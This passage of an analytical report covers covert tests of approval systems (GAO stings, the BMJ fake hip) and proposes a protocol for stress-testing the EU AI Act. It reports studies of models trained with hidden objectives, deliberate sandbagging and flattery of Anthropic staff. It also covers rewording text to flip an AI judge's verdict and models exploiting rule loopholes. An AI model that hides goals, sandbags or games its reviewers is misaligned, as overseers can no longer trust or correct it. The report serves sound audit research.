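The programme approved 15 products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, which the application described as "surprisingly quiet". EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system alerted staff only to unusual numbers. But staff asked no questions about a heat pump claimed to be at least 20% more efficient than any similar product on the list. They did query an equally implausible figure for a dehumidifier, and the investigators replied by email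 that it was correct.

Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification:

| | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent verification required | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's word accepted | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Officials rejected a ventilating fan because the laboratory named in the application had never tested it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. They approved an air cleaner, which the fake company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The investigators left the form's field for a safety test file number blank, confirmed by email that the product met the standard, and got the label.

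If verification had made no difference, there would have been only a 3 in 136 chance (about 2%) that both rejections would fall among the three products that needed verification and got an answer. So the requirement probably helped, but only when an official contacted the laboratory or insisted on its certificate.

The EPA had published a plan for more independent testing in December 2009, during the investigation, so GAO probably sped up a reform that was already planned. In April 2010 the EPA stopped approving products automatically and began to require laboratory reports. Since 2011 a recognised laboratory has had to test each product and an independent certifier has had to review the results before the product gets the label. Certifiers also test a sample of labelled models every year.

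The reform made it much harder to get a label for a product that does not exist, but it is less clear whether it made real products more efficient. In the first full year of the new sample tests, the EPA reported that more than 95% of models complied. But its inspector general had tested 60 labelled products in 2009, before the reform, and about 98% met the standard. Most real manufacturers were apparently honest even when nobody checked. GAO reviewed the programme again in 2011 but does not seem to have repeated the covert test.

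### Ethics boards

In the United States, an ethics board must approve most medical trials on people. Some boards are private companies that charge for their reviews. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony to Congress, describes how GAO investigators sent three of these boards a proposal to test a fictitious device that surgeons would implant in women to help them heal after surgery. The device matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) examples of devices with significant risk. The investigators had no medical expertise and wrote the proposal using information from the internet. They forged a researcher's CV and medical licence and claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale.

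Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read and then approved the trial unanimously. It described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". Nobody at Coast had asked for the animal studies mentioned in the proposal or looked up the clearance in the FDA's public database.

The other two boards asked for evidence that the investigators did not have the expertise to invent. One wanted the results of the animal studies, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of the second board later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators withdrew both applications.

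None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or CV. The two careful boards did not notice that the company was fake, but they stopped the dangerous trial because they asked for evidence of safety. A board that only checked identities would have caught this applicant but not a real company with the same device.

GAO also invented an ethics board. Medical Device Daily (2009) reports that its president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board through an online form and then accepted it as the overseer of research at the fake device company, which allowed the company to apply for federal research money.

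Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, or roughly ten each per working day. They checked that the forms were complete but did not verify the information in them. Officials told GAO that more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because the later application for money would probably expose a fake.

But the company had already used its approval number to look respectable, and staff at one of the boards that turned it down said the number had given it credibility. A real company also sent the fake board a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The AI Act's public database could mislead buyers in the same way, because providers enter most of the information about high-risk systems themselves and buyers may mistake an entry for an approval.

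Coast began requiring staff to verify licences and confirm that companies exist. The FDA sent it a warning letter in April 2009, and Coast closed soon afterwards. From July 2009, boards that review FDA-regulated products also had to register with the government. That rule predates Kutz's testimony, and it would not have stopped GAO, whose fake board had registered without difficulty.

### The fake hip

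In 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal-on-metal hip implant from a fictitious company. They modelled it on one that its maker, DePuy, had recalled worldwide in 2010. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the fake implant's file disclosed that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

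Reporters posing as a Chinese manufacturer's representatives approached 14 of Europe's 78 notified bodies. Accounts of the result differ. *New scandal over Medical Devices* (2012), by EPHA, an alliance of public health groups, reports that four raised concerns and three were happy to approve the hip straight away. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions provisional approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic. But Godlee (2012), who edited the BMJ at the time, writes in *Undercover action* that the reporters submitted their dossier to only one body. At least two of the three bodies happy to approve the hip were therefore reacting to a sales conversation or a brochure.

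| Notified body | How far the application went | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EVPÚ, Slovakia | Contract signed, half the fee paid, dossier reviewed | Accepted the design but still wanted manufacturing documents and a factory visit |
| ITC, Czech Republic | Conversations | Promised not to put "obstacles" in the way |
| Hungarian bodies | Enquiries | Made no offer, according to a government inquiry |
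| The rest | Enquiries | Mixed, from concern about the implant to offers of an easier process |

No notified body certified the hip implant. One accepted its design after reading the file, and a few others sounded willing. Some later accounts claim more than this. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, for example, cites the test to illustrate how to get a sub-standard product approved.

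EVPÚ charged €2,750, the lowest price the reporters found. *UK daily investigates Slovak licensing body* (Cuprik, 2012) reports that EVPÚ marked the pages on the hip's main features "OK". Its staff told the reporters that only four applications had failed in five years, and admitted that they "cross the line" by advising clients, which the rules forbid.

EVPÚ replied that it had not finished its assessment and was still waiting for test reports and other documents. The Slovak office that supervises it agreed, and added that nobody can call a product unsafe merely because a similar one was dangerous. Although that is true in general, the problem with metal ions was described in this product's own file. EVPÚ also said it had no right to search the European database of dangerous devices. If so, the failure was partly due to a lack of access, which legislators could easily fix.

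After EVPÚ accepted the design, most of the remaining checks could reveal that the company was fake, but not that the hip was toxic. The factory visit would have exposed the reporters, who had no factory, but it would probably not have stopped a real manufacturer with the same design, a clean factory and complete paperwork.

The evidence on the other bodies is weaker. An ITC representative was secretly recorded saying that the company was on the side of manufacturers, "not on the side of the patients". In Seoul, the reporters met a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes the firm's presentation as a sales pitch that all but guaranteed the hip access to the European market, but we can't tell from a sales pitch what a technical reviewer would have decided. SGS, which has an office in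 Budapest, said its technical review would have stopped the hip, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, from Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources, reports that the Hungarian bodies knew about the risks and made no offer because they had too little data. The reporters never submitted a file in Hungary, so nobody can check either claim.

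The real implant's history is better evidence that Europe's approval system could miss this hazard. DePuy's hip had been on sale in Europe for years. According to a parliamentary debate in Hansard (2013), Australia, which keeps a register of joint replacements, spotted problems with metal hips in 2007 and withdrew them in 2009. The British regulator learned of safety concerns only in April 2010 because its Australian counterpart had not passed on the data, and surgeons kept implanting risky hips in the meantime.

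Ministers reacted quickly to the fake hip. Britain's health secretary promised to end a "completely unacceptable weakness". The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia accused of licensing dangerous replacement joints made in Asia* (2012) reports that the Slovak anti-corruption police would look into the case. Over the next several years, the number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from 75 to 58. The test was only one cause of the decline. The PIP scandal had broken earlier, and the European Commission had proposed stricter rules a month before the articles appeared.

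### Netting from a bag of mandarins

The Dutch journalist Jet Schouten later presented notified bodies with netting from a bag of mandarin oranges as surgical mesh, which surgeons implant to support weak tissue. *Medical device industry* (Lenzer, 2018) reports that Schouten convinced them it was genuine. As far as is known, she received encouraging answers but no certificate, so her test probably went no further than the one with the fake hip.

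Schouten's result inspired the Implant Files, an investigation by 252 journalists in 36 countries. They collected more than 5.4 million reports of device problems and linked malfunctions to 1.7 million injuries and nearly 83,000 deaths over ten years. The reports came from the FDA in the United States, where notified bodies have no role, so they do not show how often notified bodies approve bad products. The FDA also warns that a report alone does not prove that a device caused the harm.

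### Radioactive material

GAO has also tried several times to get licences for radioactive material through sham companies. In 2007 it reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had granted a licence to one such company. GAO had withdrawn an application to a state regulator after officials said they would inspect the premises. The Commission then tightened its checks on new applicants. GAO tried again with three sham companies and reported in 2016 that one had obtained a licence.

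A change from one success in two attempts to one in three is not evidence of improvement, because three attempts with a 50% chance of success each would produce at most one success half the time. In 2022 GAO reported that suppliers had accepted forged licences and sold it material, a weakness it had already pointed out in 2007. GAO refused the deliveries. Stricter licensing does not help much if suppliers do not check that a licence is real.

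### What covert tests prove

A single wrong approval proves that an approval system can fail, but the samples in these tests are far too small to show how often it does. One approval from three ethics boards gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true approval rate. That interval also assumes random selection, whereas GAO searched online and picked three boards with less burdensome paperwork than others, which probably made an approval more likely.

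But a dishonest company would choose its board in the same way. If one notified body in ten would certify a dangerous implant and a manufacturer tries 14 at random, the chance that at least one certifies it is 1 − 0.9^14, or 77%. One certificate opens the whole EU market, so a low average failure rate gives little protection if applicants can shop around. When the reporters submitted their hip implant for approval, the system also kept failed applications secret. Andrew Miller, who chaired the parliamentary committee on medical implants, complained in Hansard that a refusal by one regulator counted as commercially confidential when the manufacturer approached another.

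The AI Act makes this harder by requiring notified bodies to inform each other when they refuse to approve a provider's quality management system. A provider could still sound out several bodies informally before applying, as the reporters did, and no refusal would go on record.

GAO's tests also provide better evidence that officials accept lies than that they overlook dangers. All 20 Energy Star products met the programme's requirements on paper, but the data were false. Coast believed the FDA had cleared the device it approved, so its approval shows that it failed to verify a claim, but is weaker evidence that it could not recognise a dangerous device. GAO also did not have an independent expert confirm how dangerous the device would have been. It relied on the FDA's list of examples and the opinions of the two boards that objected, and Kutz notes that GAO did not verify those opinions.

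All of these tests stopped before a product reached customers, so they reveal little about controls after sale. Energy Star officials told GAO that competitors test each other's products and report false claims. Complaints from competitors did lead to a 2008 agreement on how LG should test its refrigerators, and the Department of Energy later ordered the company to remove the label from some of them. But competitors could not test the fake alarm clock because it did not exist. To measure controls after sale, a tester would have to put a real product on the market, which is hard to justify if the product is dangerous.

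Energy Star officials also argued that the law deters real companies, because lying to the government is a crime. GAO's investigators had no reason to fear prosecution, so their success rate is weak evidence of how many real companies would try the same thing. The inspector general's 98% figure suggests that few did. The application forms could have warned companies more clearly, though. GAO found that they cited the wrong part of the US legal code and that some left the warning out.

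### The case against deception, and the replies

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that GAO's test was an illegal fraud. According to Medical Device Daily, the company accused GAO of mail and wire fraud and of breaking Virginia law by forging a medical licence. Its lawyers argued that Congress had also violated the separation of powers. Congress and GAO replied that the investigation was within their powers.

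Coast had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and had laid off at least five people. It said no patient in a trial it had reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. Dueber also thought Congress should have called industry leaders to a conference and asked them what needed fixing.

A conference might have produced a useful list of weaknesses, but a board that skips checks is unlikely to say so there. The forged documents do not fully excuse Coast, because the other two boards received the same proposal and asked for the missing evidence. Coast also uncovered the fraud itself about four months after the approval, once a congressional committee had asked it for documents, through checks it could have made before it voted.

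Dueber's complaint about the consequences is stronger. GAO tested three boards out of many and did not name them in its testimony. But the committee called Dueber to a public hearing, and his company closed within weeks. Other boards may have been just as careless but never received the proposal. A test this small can't show which company deserves to go out of business, though it is a good reason to change the rules for every board.

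Covert tests can also mislead outsiders. Real companies tried to buy products from two of GAO's fake manufacturers because they had seen them on the Energy Star website. When a real company sent its surgery proposal to GAO's fake ethics board, the investigators declined the work and destroyed the documents. If they had accepted it, the company might have relied on approval from a board that did not exist.

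The notified bodies in the hip test objected more to how the *Telegraph* reported the test than to being deceived. EVPÚ and ITC both said the newspaper had made them look bad by editing its secret recordings. Publishing the full recordings and correspondence would have let readers judge that complaint and see how far each body had gone toward approving the hip.

Godlee defended the hip test by arguing that the public interest was pressing and that the BMJ could not have got the information any other way. The journal's ethics committee approved the plan in advance, as it had for a study published in 1998, in which the BMJ sent hundreds of reviewers a paper with deliberate errors. The journal ran its first covert test in 1868, when its editor posed in a newspaper advertisement as a father looking for someone to take in his illegitimate child. He wanted to expose people who took such babies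 for money and let them die, and he received 333 replies. The campaign that followed helped bring about legislation.

Godlee wrote that the BMJ would think the end justified the means if the hip test had a similar effect. This standard is risky because it rewards testers for finding a scandal. If all 14 notified bodies had rejected the hip, patients would have learned something just as valuable. Requiring approval from an ethics committee is a better safeguard, since the committee has to weigh the deception before anyone knows the result.

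## Trials of AI reviewers on deliberately flawed systems and documents

GAO and the BMJ presented fake products to real reviewers. In the closest experiments with AI, researchers planted flaws in AI systems or in documents about them, but the reviewers were law graduates, other researchers or AI models. None of these experiments put a hazardous AI system before a real certifier or authority. By using substitute reviewers, the researchers could run far more trials than GAO and the BMJ did.

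### Judging technical documentation

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment most like an assessment under the AI Act. It tests how well language models judge whether a high-risk system complies. Providers publish hardly any technical documentation, so the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional systems. The systems cover eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. Each excerpt deals with Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15 of the Act.

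The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini a system and an article and told it to propose a subtle, realistic breach. The model then wrote excerpts of documentation for a system with that breach. The instructions ruled out breaches that consisted of lies or missing details in the file, so a reviewer has to decide whether something the provider discloses is a breach rather than find something hidden. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance.

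One excerpt describes software that warns of road hazards. Its training data came mostly from wealthy central districts. Outlying districts had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the software underestimated the risk there by 17% on average. The provider gave those districts more weight, which did not fully solve the problem, and put a warning in the manual. The emergency-call provider took much the same approach in its minimal file.

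Three legal experts rated how likely this system was to comply with Article 10, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They gave it 2, 3 and 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3. The expert who gave it 2 said a 1 would have been too harsh because Article 10 sets few clear limits.

Six people with legal training, from a student to qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts, and each excerpt received three ratings. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One credit-scoring excerpt got a 1 and two 5s. Marino and colleagues consider this level of agreement too low for strong conclusions, and note that the experts had no court rulings or finished standards to guide them.

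The researchers then had ten language models rate the same excerpts and compared each rating with the experts' median. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Same rating as experts | Higher (more lenient) | Lower (stricter) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| o3 mini | 44% | 54% | 2% |
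| o3 | 38% | 21% | 41% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' on all but seven excerpts. On average, five of the ten models were more lenient than the experts and five were stricter. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that wrongly passing a system is the worse error, because nobody then fixes it. By that standard, o3 mini would be a poor reviewer. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh cut its average leniency from 0.46 points to 0.13, but raised its average error from 0.56 points to 0.64.

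These figures measure agreement with the experts. Marino and colleagues do not treat the planted violations as correct answers, so the experiment gives no detection rate. The experts may have missed some violations themselves. They gave 154 ratings of 4 or 5, but the 40 excerpts steered towards compliance received only 120 ratings in total, so at least 34 of the 240 ratings for the other excerpts (14%) were favourable. In each of those cases, either the expert overlooked the violation or GPT-4.1 mini failed to write a clear one into the text.

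A reviewer who sees only a file also depends on what the provider chose to measure. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the emergency-call software's accent gap if the file gave results only by sex. A reviewer could ask for results by accent, but the models in this experiment could not ask questions or run tests. They also date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

### Public compliance checkers

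Free online tools already give companies automated opinions on how the AI Act applies to them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, including one from the European Commission. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

The researchers described six cases: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They entered each description into the eight questionnaire-based tools and collected 48 reports. The study tests whether the tools cover the law, not whether they detect a dangerous product, because the researchers did not plant hidden hazards in the cases.

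Ten of the 12 tools cover the Act's bans and its definition of high-risk systems, but only four or five cover any given requirement in Articles 9 to 15. The eight questionnaires cover less than the other tools. Only one covers Articles 9 to 14, and none covers Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The emergency-call company could answer every question honestly, learn that its software is high-risk, and never have to consider how accurate the software is for callers with strong accents. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tools aim only to identify a system's risk class.

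The researchers found no tool that checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One questionnaire classifies all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns police use in public places. A company that uses such a system lawfully has to falsely tick "none" to continue.

Tao and colleagues also warn that users could get a more favorable result by leaving out facts, describing the system vaguely or arguing with a chatbot, but they did not measure how often this works. In one conversation they reproduce, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk, which was correct, after the user objected. This is better evidence that the chatbot is unreliable than that users can cheat it. The same chatbot also classified one system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5.

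Most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves, so a free checker's report may be the only outside opinion they get, though it has no legal force. A provider who deliberately misclassified a system could also present a favourable report as evidence of an honest mistake, which would make a fine under Article 80 less likely.

In *Penumbra*, Rhodes (2026) measured how much wording can affect an AI reviewer's verdict. He wrote rules for a financial advice assistant and had two AI judges decide whether its answers complied. A program then edited the answers, starting with a few words at a time, until the verdict changed. It found 144 pairs of nearly identical answers with different verdicts, covering 47 of the 60 rules tested. The median difference between paired answers was 14 words. With rules for a medical assistant, it was eight.

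Some of these changes justified a different verdict. In one pair, three added words disclosed that a company depended on a few customers, a risk the assistant had found but left out. In 66 of the 144 pairs, the verdict changed only because the two judges disagreed about one of the versions. Rhodes did not compare the judges with humans, and neither set of rules was the AI Act. Still, a provider with unlimited access to an authority's AI reviewer might reword a file until it passed, without changing the system it describes. An authority could prevent this by keeping its reviewer private and checking the file's main claims against the system.

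### Models with planted flaws

Other researchers have had auditors examine the AI model directly. In a study Anthropic published in March 2025, one group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. This suggests that access matters, but because only one team had limited access, the difference could also be due to skill or luck.

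In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The auditors could not do so from the models' answers alone. The study used ten models and a single team of auditors, who could not repeat the exercise once they knew which models were underperforming on purpose. The researchers therefore say that the study cannot give a detection rate, and present it as a way to find weaknesses in auditing methods.

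In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor, since researchers can restart an agent with no memory of earlier attempts. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were serious, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or writing code that cheats on tests, while others, such as flattery, were milder. None of the models readily disclosed its behaviour when asked.

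The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and use many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
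| Chat, and have the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

Access to the model's internals helped with some models, but never as much as the best text-only tools. The agent often failed to use its tools well. When it adjusted the model to be more honest, the model's output described faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. An assessor therefore needs both the right to see internal data and the skill to interpret it.

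The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat simply chatting with the model by more than about two percentage points. A certifier that had tested its methods only on the easiest group would overestimate how much it could catch.

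One hidden behaviour resembled Volkswagen's software. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the agent could have the model write user messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, which the agent followed up. With this ability, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

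Many commercial chat products do not let customers do this, so an assessor looking for hidden behaviour would need more than an ordinary customer account.

The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could guess ten times, which probably made its success rates higher than they would be in a real assessment. Sheshadri and colleagues add that flaws planted through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own. However, Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a stronger auditor might do better.

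AuditBench also has no clean models for comparison, so it cannot show how often the agent would flag a harmless model. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) mixed clean and sabotaged research records in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. They found that human auditors fully identified 17% of the planted flaws and Claude Fable 5.1 identified 32%.

A research model is also not a product, so it has no intended purpose, technical documentation or instructions for use. Without these, an auditor can find out what is wrong with the model but not whether it breaches the AI Act, whereas a notified body would have to determine both.

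### AI that finds loopholes

AI can also look for flaws in the rule itself. Yew and colleagues searched the AI Act for loopholes by hand, and a reliable AI tool could search every new draft for them.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested AI reviewers on flaws planted in legislation. The title borrows "zero-day" from software, where it refers to a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. They give the real example of Australia's 2017 crisis, when people noticed that several members of parliament held a second citizenship, which the constitution had forbidden since 1901. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the crisis disrupted the government for about 18 months.

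Volunteer lawyers took existing laws and made small changes that looked harmless but broke something important. Each altered law took them three to ten hours. In one, slightly narrower definitions legalized conduct that most lawyers would expect to be illegal. Six language models from mid-2025 received both versions of each law and had to explain what had gone wrong.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 10% of the puzzles, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 solved 7%, and the other four solved between 2% and 5%. Sadler and Sherburn write that human experts would do much better, but they did not test any. They shortened the laws, which made the puzzles easier than searching real legislation. But they counted only the planted flaw, so a model got no credit for finding a different, genuine loophole. No results for newer models appear to be public, and these scores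 are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Results from tax law, where companies have long paid experts to find loopholes, are more encouraging. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, report that a language model identified an apparently new way to reduce US taxes. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a prototype that combines ordinary language with a formal planning language, and used it to expose avoidance schemes in a case study. A single discovery shows that AI can find a loophole, but it doesn't show how many loopholes AI misses.

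In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes authorities or companies had later closed, and removed the amendments that closed them. They then trained a mid-sized open model to score as high as it could in simulations of the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. In one simulation, a traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply.

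The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. In the airline example, a single plan exploited nine of the ten loopholes. The plan included booking a cheaper flight with a stop at the real destination, travelling with hand luggage only and skipping the last leg.

The training itself added little to the total. Without it, the same model found 54% of the loopholes when the researchers sampled the same number of plans. The model may have read about some of these loopholes, which were public knowledge. But memory cannot explain the whole result, because the untrained model also found 61% of the loopholes planted in 20 invented worlds, while the trained model found 52%.

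The difference between the 10% and 61% results does not show how much AI improved in the year between the two experiments, because the tasks and scoring differed. Sadler and Sherburn required a model to identify one exact flaw in a legal text. Liu and colleagues let a model make many attempts, told it in effect which rules to satisfy and what to aim for, and counted any plan that used a known loophole as a success.

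In their simulation, the researchers also tested repairs by adding a rule to close each loophole the model found. In five 100-round simulations, the model kept finding more, and some of its later plans reused an old trick while keeping to the wording of the new rule. This supports the worry that specific repairs to the AI Act would stop only the tricks somebody has already thought of. When the researchers asked the model to review its own plans, it recognised only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

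AI models ran the simulation and decided whether each plan matched a known loophole. In a sample of 100 of these decisions, the AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 93. Liu and colleagues sent no plans to any agency or market, so they could not learn whether an official would have accepted one. A court that looks at a law's purpose might reject a plan that satisfied the simulation. The researchers recommend that human experts check any loophole a model proposes before anyone acts on it.

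## How to design a stress test of an AI rule

An expert can confirm that a proposed loophole works, but can't tell from that one example how many others exist or how often a reviewer would stop a hazardous system. To estimate those numbers, a tester needs a batch of submissions and must know in advance which are hazardous. Most of the method for such a test already exists in software engineering, and financial supervisors have worked out much of how to organise one.

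### Planted bugs

A program can pass all its automatic tests either because it is sound or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, measures how strong the tests are. A programmer makes many copies of the program, changes one small detail in each, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on every copy. The tests' score is the share of altered copies that fail, leaving out copies where the change does not affect what the program does.

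The score is useful only if tests that catch artificial bugs also catch real ones. René Just and colleagues checked this in 2014 with 357 real bugs from five programs. Tests that caught more artificial bugs generally caught more real ones too, but about a quarter of the real bugs had no good artificial counterpart. A wrong algorithm, for example, is hard to imitate with a small edit.

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a related method, fault seeding, in the early 1970s. It uses planted bugs to estimate how many real bugs remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch has marks.

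A stress test of a rule replaces the altered programs with hazardous systems, and the automatic tests with the rule and the people who apply it.

### The protocol

1. **Name the harm.** For emergency-call software, it could be that people with strong accents wait longer for an ambulance than other people in equal danger. With a vaguer aim, such as preventing unfairness, the testers could decide afterwards which misses count.
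2. **List the hazards.** Testers collect designs that could cause the harm from accident reports, court cases and AI-generated proposals. The strategies that Yew and colleagues describe are a good start, because each has to save the firm money, which rules out far-fetched ones. In one, a customer changes a system's behaviour through its prompt instead of retraining it, then argues that this is not a "substantial modification" and that the provider's duties do not apply.
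3. **Build the flawed submissions.** Each is a complete system or file with one planted flaw. The lawyers who altered laws for Sadler and Sherburn looked for "load-bearing" clauses, where a minor change has major consequences. In a technical file, the choice of groups in the accuracy table is load-bearing. At the three to ten hours those lawyers needed per law, 30 files would take 90 to 300 hours of expert time, and working systems would take longer.
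4. **Add safe controls.** The best controls are the same systems without the flaw. No reviewer should see both versions.
5. **Seal the answers.** A panel that neither builds nor reviews the submissions decides whether each one is hazardous and whether it complies with the rule. An outsider keeps these answers until the end.
6. **Submit them.** Reviewers receive the submissions in random order, without knowing which have flaws or how many do. They get their usual time, pay and access, and they may ask questions.
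7. **Score the results.** A refusal counts as a detection only if the reviewer names the planted flaw. Marino and Lane want automated checkers to be just as specific, for instance by naming the faulty data set and the provision it breaches, because nobody can start a repair from a bare verdict of "non-compliant".
8. **Repair the rule and repeat.** The next round needs new flaws. Otherwise it measures whether reviewers remember the old ones.

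### Detection and false alarms

Suppose reviewers receive 30 flawed submissions and 10 safe ones, and they catch 21 of the flawed ones. The detection rate is 70%, but another 30 submissions would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.7, n is 30, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 52% to 83%. The formula treats the 30 reviews as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if the same three people review everything.

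The reviewers also refuse two of the ten safe submissions, a false-alarm rate of 20%. The confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%, so ten safe submissions are too few for a useful estimate. But a test with none would be worse, because a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

The practical effect of these rates depends on how common hazardous systems are. If 50 of 1,000 real applications are hazardous, reviewers with these rates would refuse 35 of them and approve 15. They would also refuse 190 of the 950 safe systems, more than five for every hazardous one refused. That may be acceptable if a refusal only leads to a second review, but not if it keeps a safe product off the market for a year.

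The sealed answers show where the failures come from. The 70% could break down like this:

| Submission | Number | Refused | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous and in breach of the rule | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Hazardous but compliant | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Safe and compliant | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The reviewers apply this rule very well, and only one of the nine misses is their fault. In the other eight, the rule permits the hazard, so better training would achieve little. The reviewers went beyond the rule when they refused four compliant cases, and a real provider might win an appeal against such a refusal.

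### Flaws that nobody planted

Reviewers will also find flaws that the builders did not intend. Suppose they find 14 of 20 planted flaws and 7 unplanted ones, which experts confirm are real. If reviewers find the same share of both, the total number of unplanted flaws is

7 ÷ (14/20) = 10,

so about three remain. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone widens the estimate of the total to between 8 and 15.

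The calculation assumes that unplanted flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are only half as easy to find, reviewers catch 35% of them, the total is 20, and 13 remain. AuditBench suggests that its own planted flaws were easier to find than natural ones, so it is safer to treat the total of ten as a minimum.

### Checking a repair

Reviewers might catch 21 of 30 flawed submissions before a repair and 27 of 30 new ones after it. This is only weak evidence of progress, because if nothing had changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise in the catch rate from 70% to 90%, testers need about 62 flawed submissions in each round.

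A repair also has to address the cause of the hazard, or evaders can reuse the same trick, as the model did in the simulations by Liu and colleagues. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the model's discovery of the first loophole, but it still found most of the known ones. The emergency-call provider could likewise obey a new duty to report accuracy by accent and keep selling the same software.

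AI may be able to suggest repairs as well as loopholes. In the simulation of US drug patent rules, the earliest repairs matched a 2003 law that limited repeated delays to generic drugs, and the next ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court ruling on payments to keep generics off the market. Later repairs resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Some of these similarities may come from memorized training data, since the reforms and bills were public.

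Controls are just as important in the second round, because a repair to the rule can block safe products. Suppose the new rule requires a score of at least 90% for every group of callers, and a provider tests 20 calls per group. Software that is 95% accurate for a group has about an 8% chance of scoring below 90% on those 20 calls. If it is equally accurate for ten groups, it has a 54% chance of failing for at least one of them. The rule would also need to require more than 20 test calls per group.

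### Who could lawfully run the test

National market surveillance authorities already have some of the necessary powers. Article 14(4)(j) of the European Union's market surveillance regulation, 2019/1020, lets them acquire product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the EU AI Act applies this regulation to AI systems and allows authorities to use that power remotely. An authority could pose as an ambulance service, buy the emergency-call software and run recorded calls through it. It could then demand the provider's documentation and data sets and compare them with its own results. Source code is harder to get, because the authority must first exhaust other ways of checking or show that they are insufficient.

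The law also protects the provider. The authority must act proportionately, and a member state may require it to get a court's approval first. It must keep trade secrets confidential and, except in urgent cases, give the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure.

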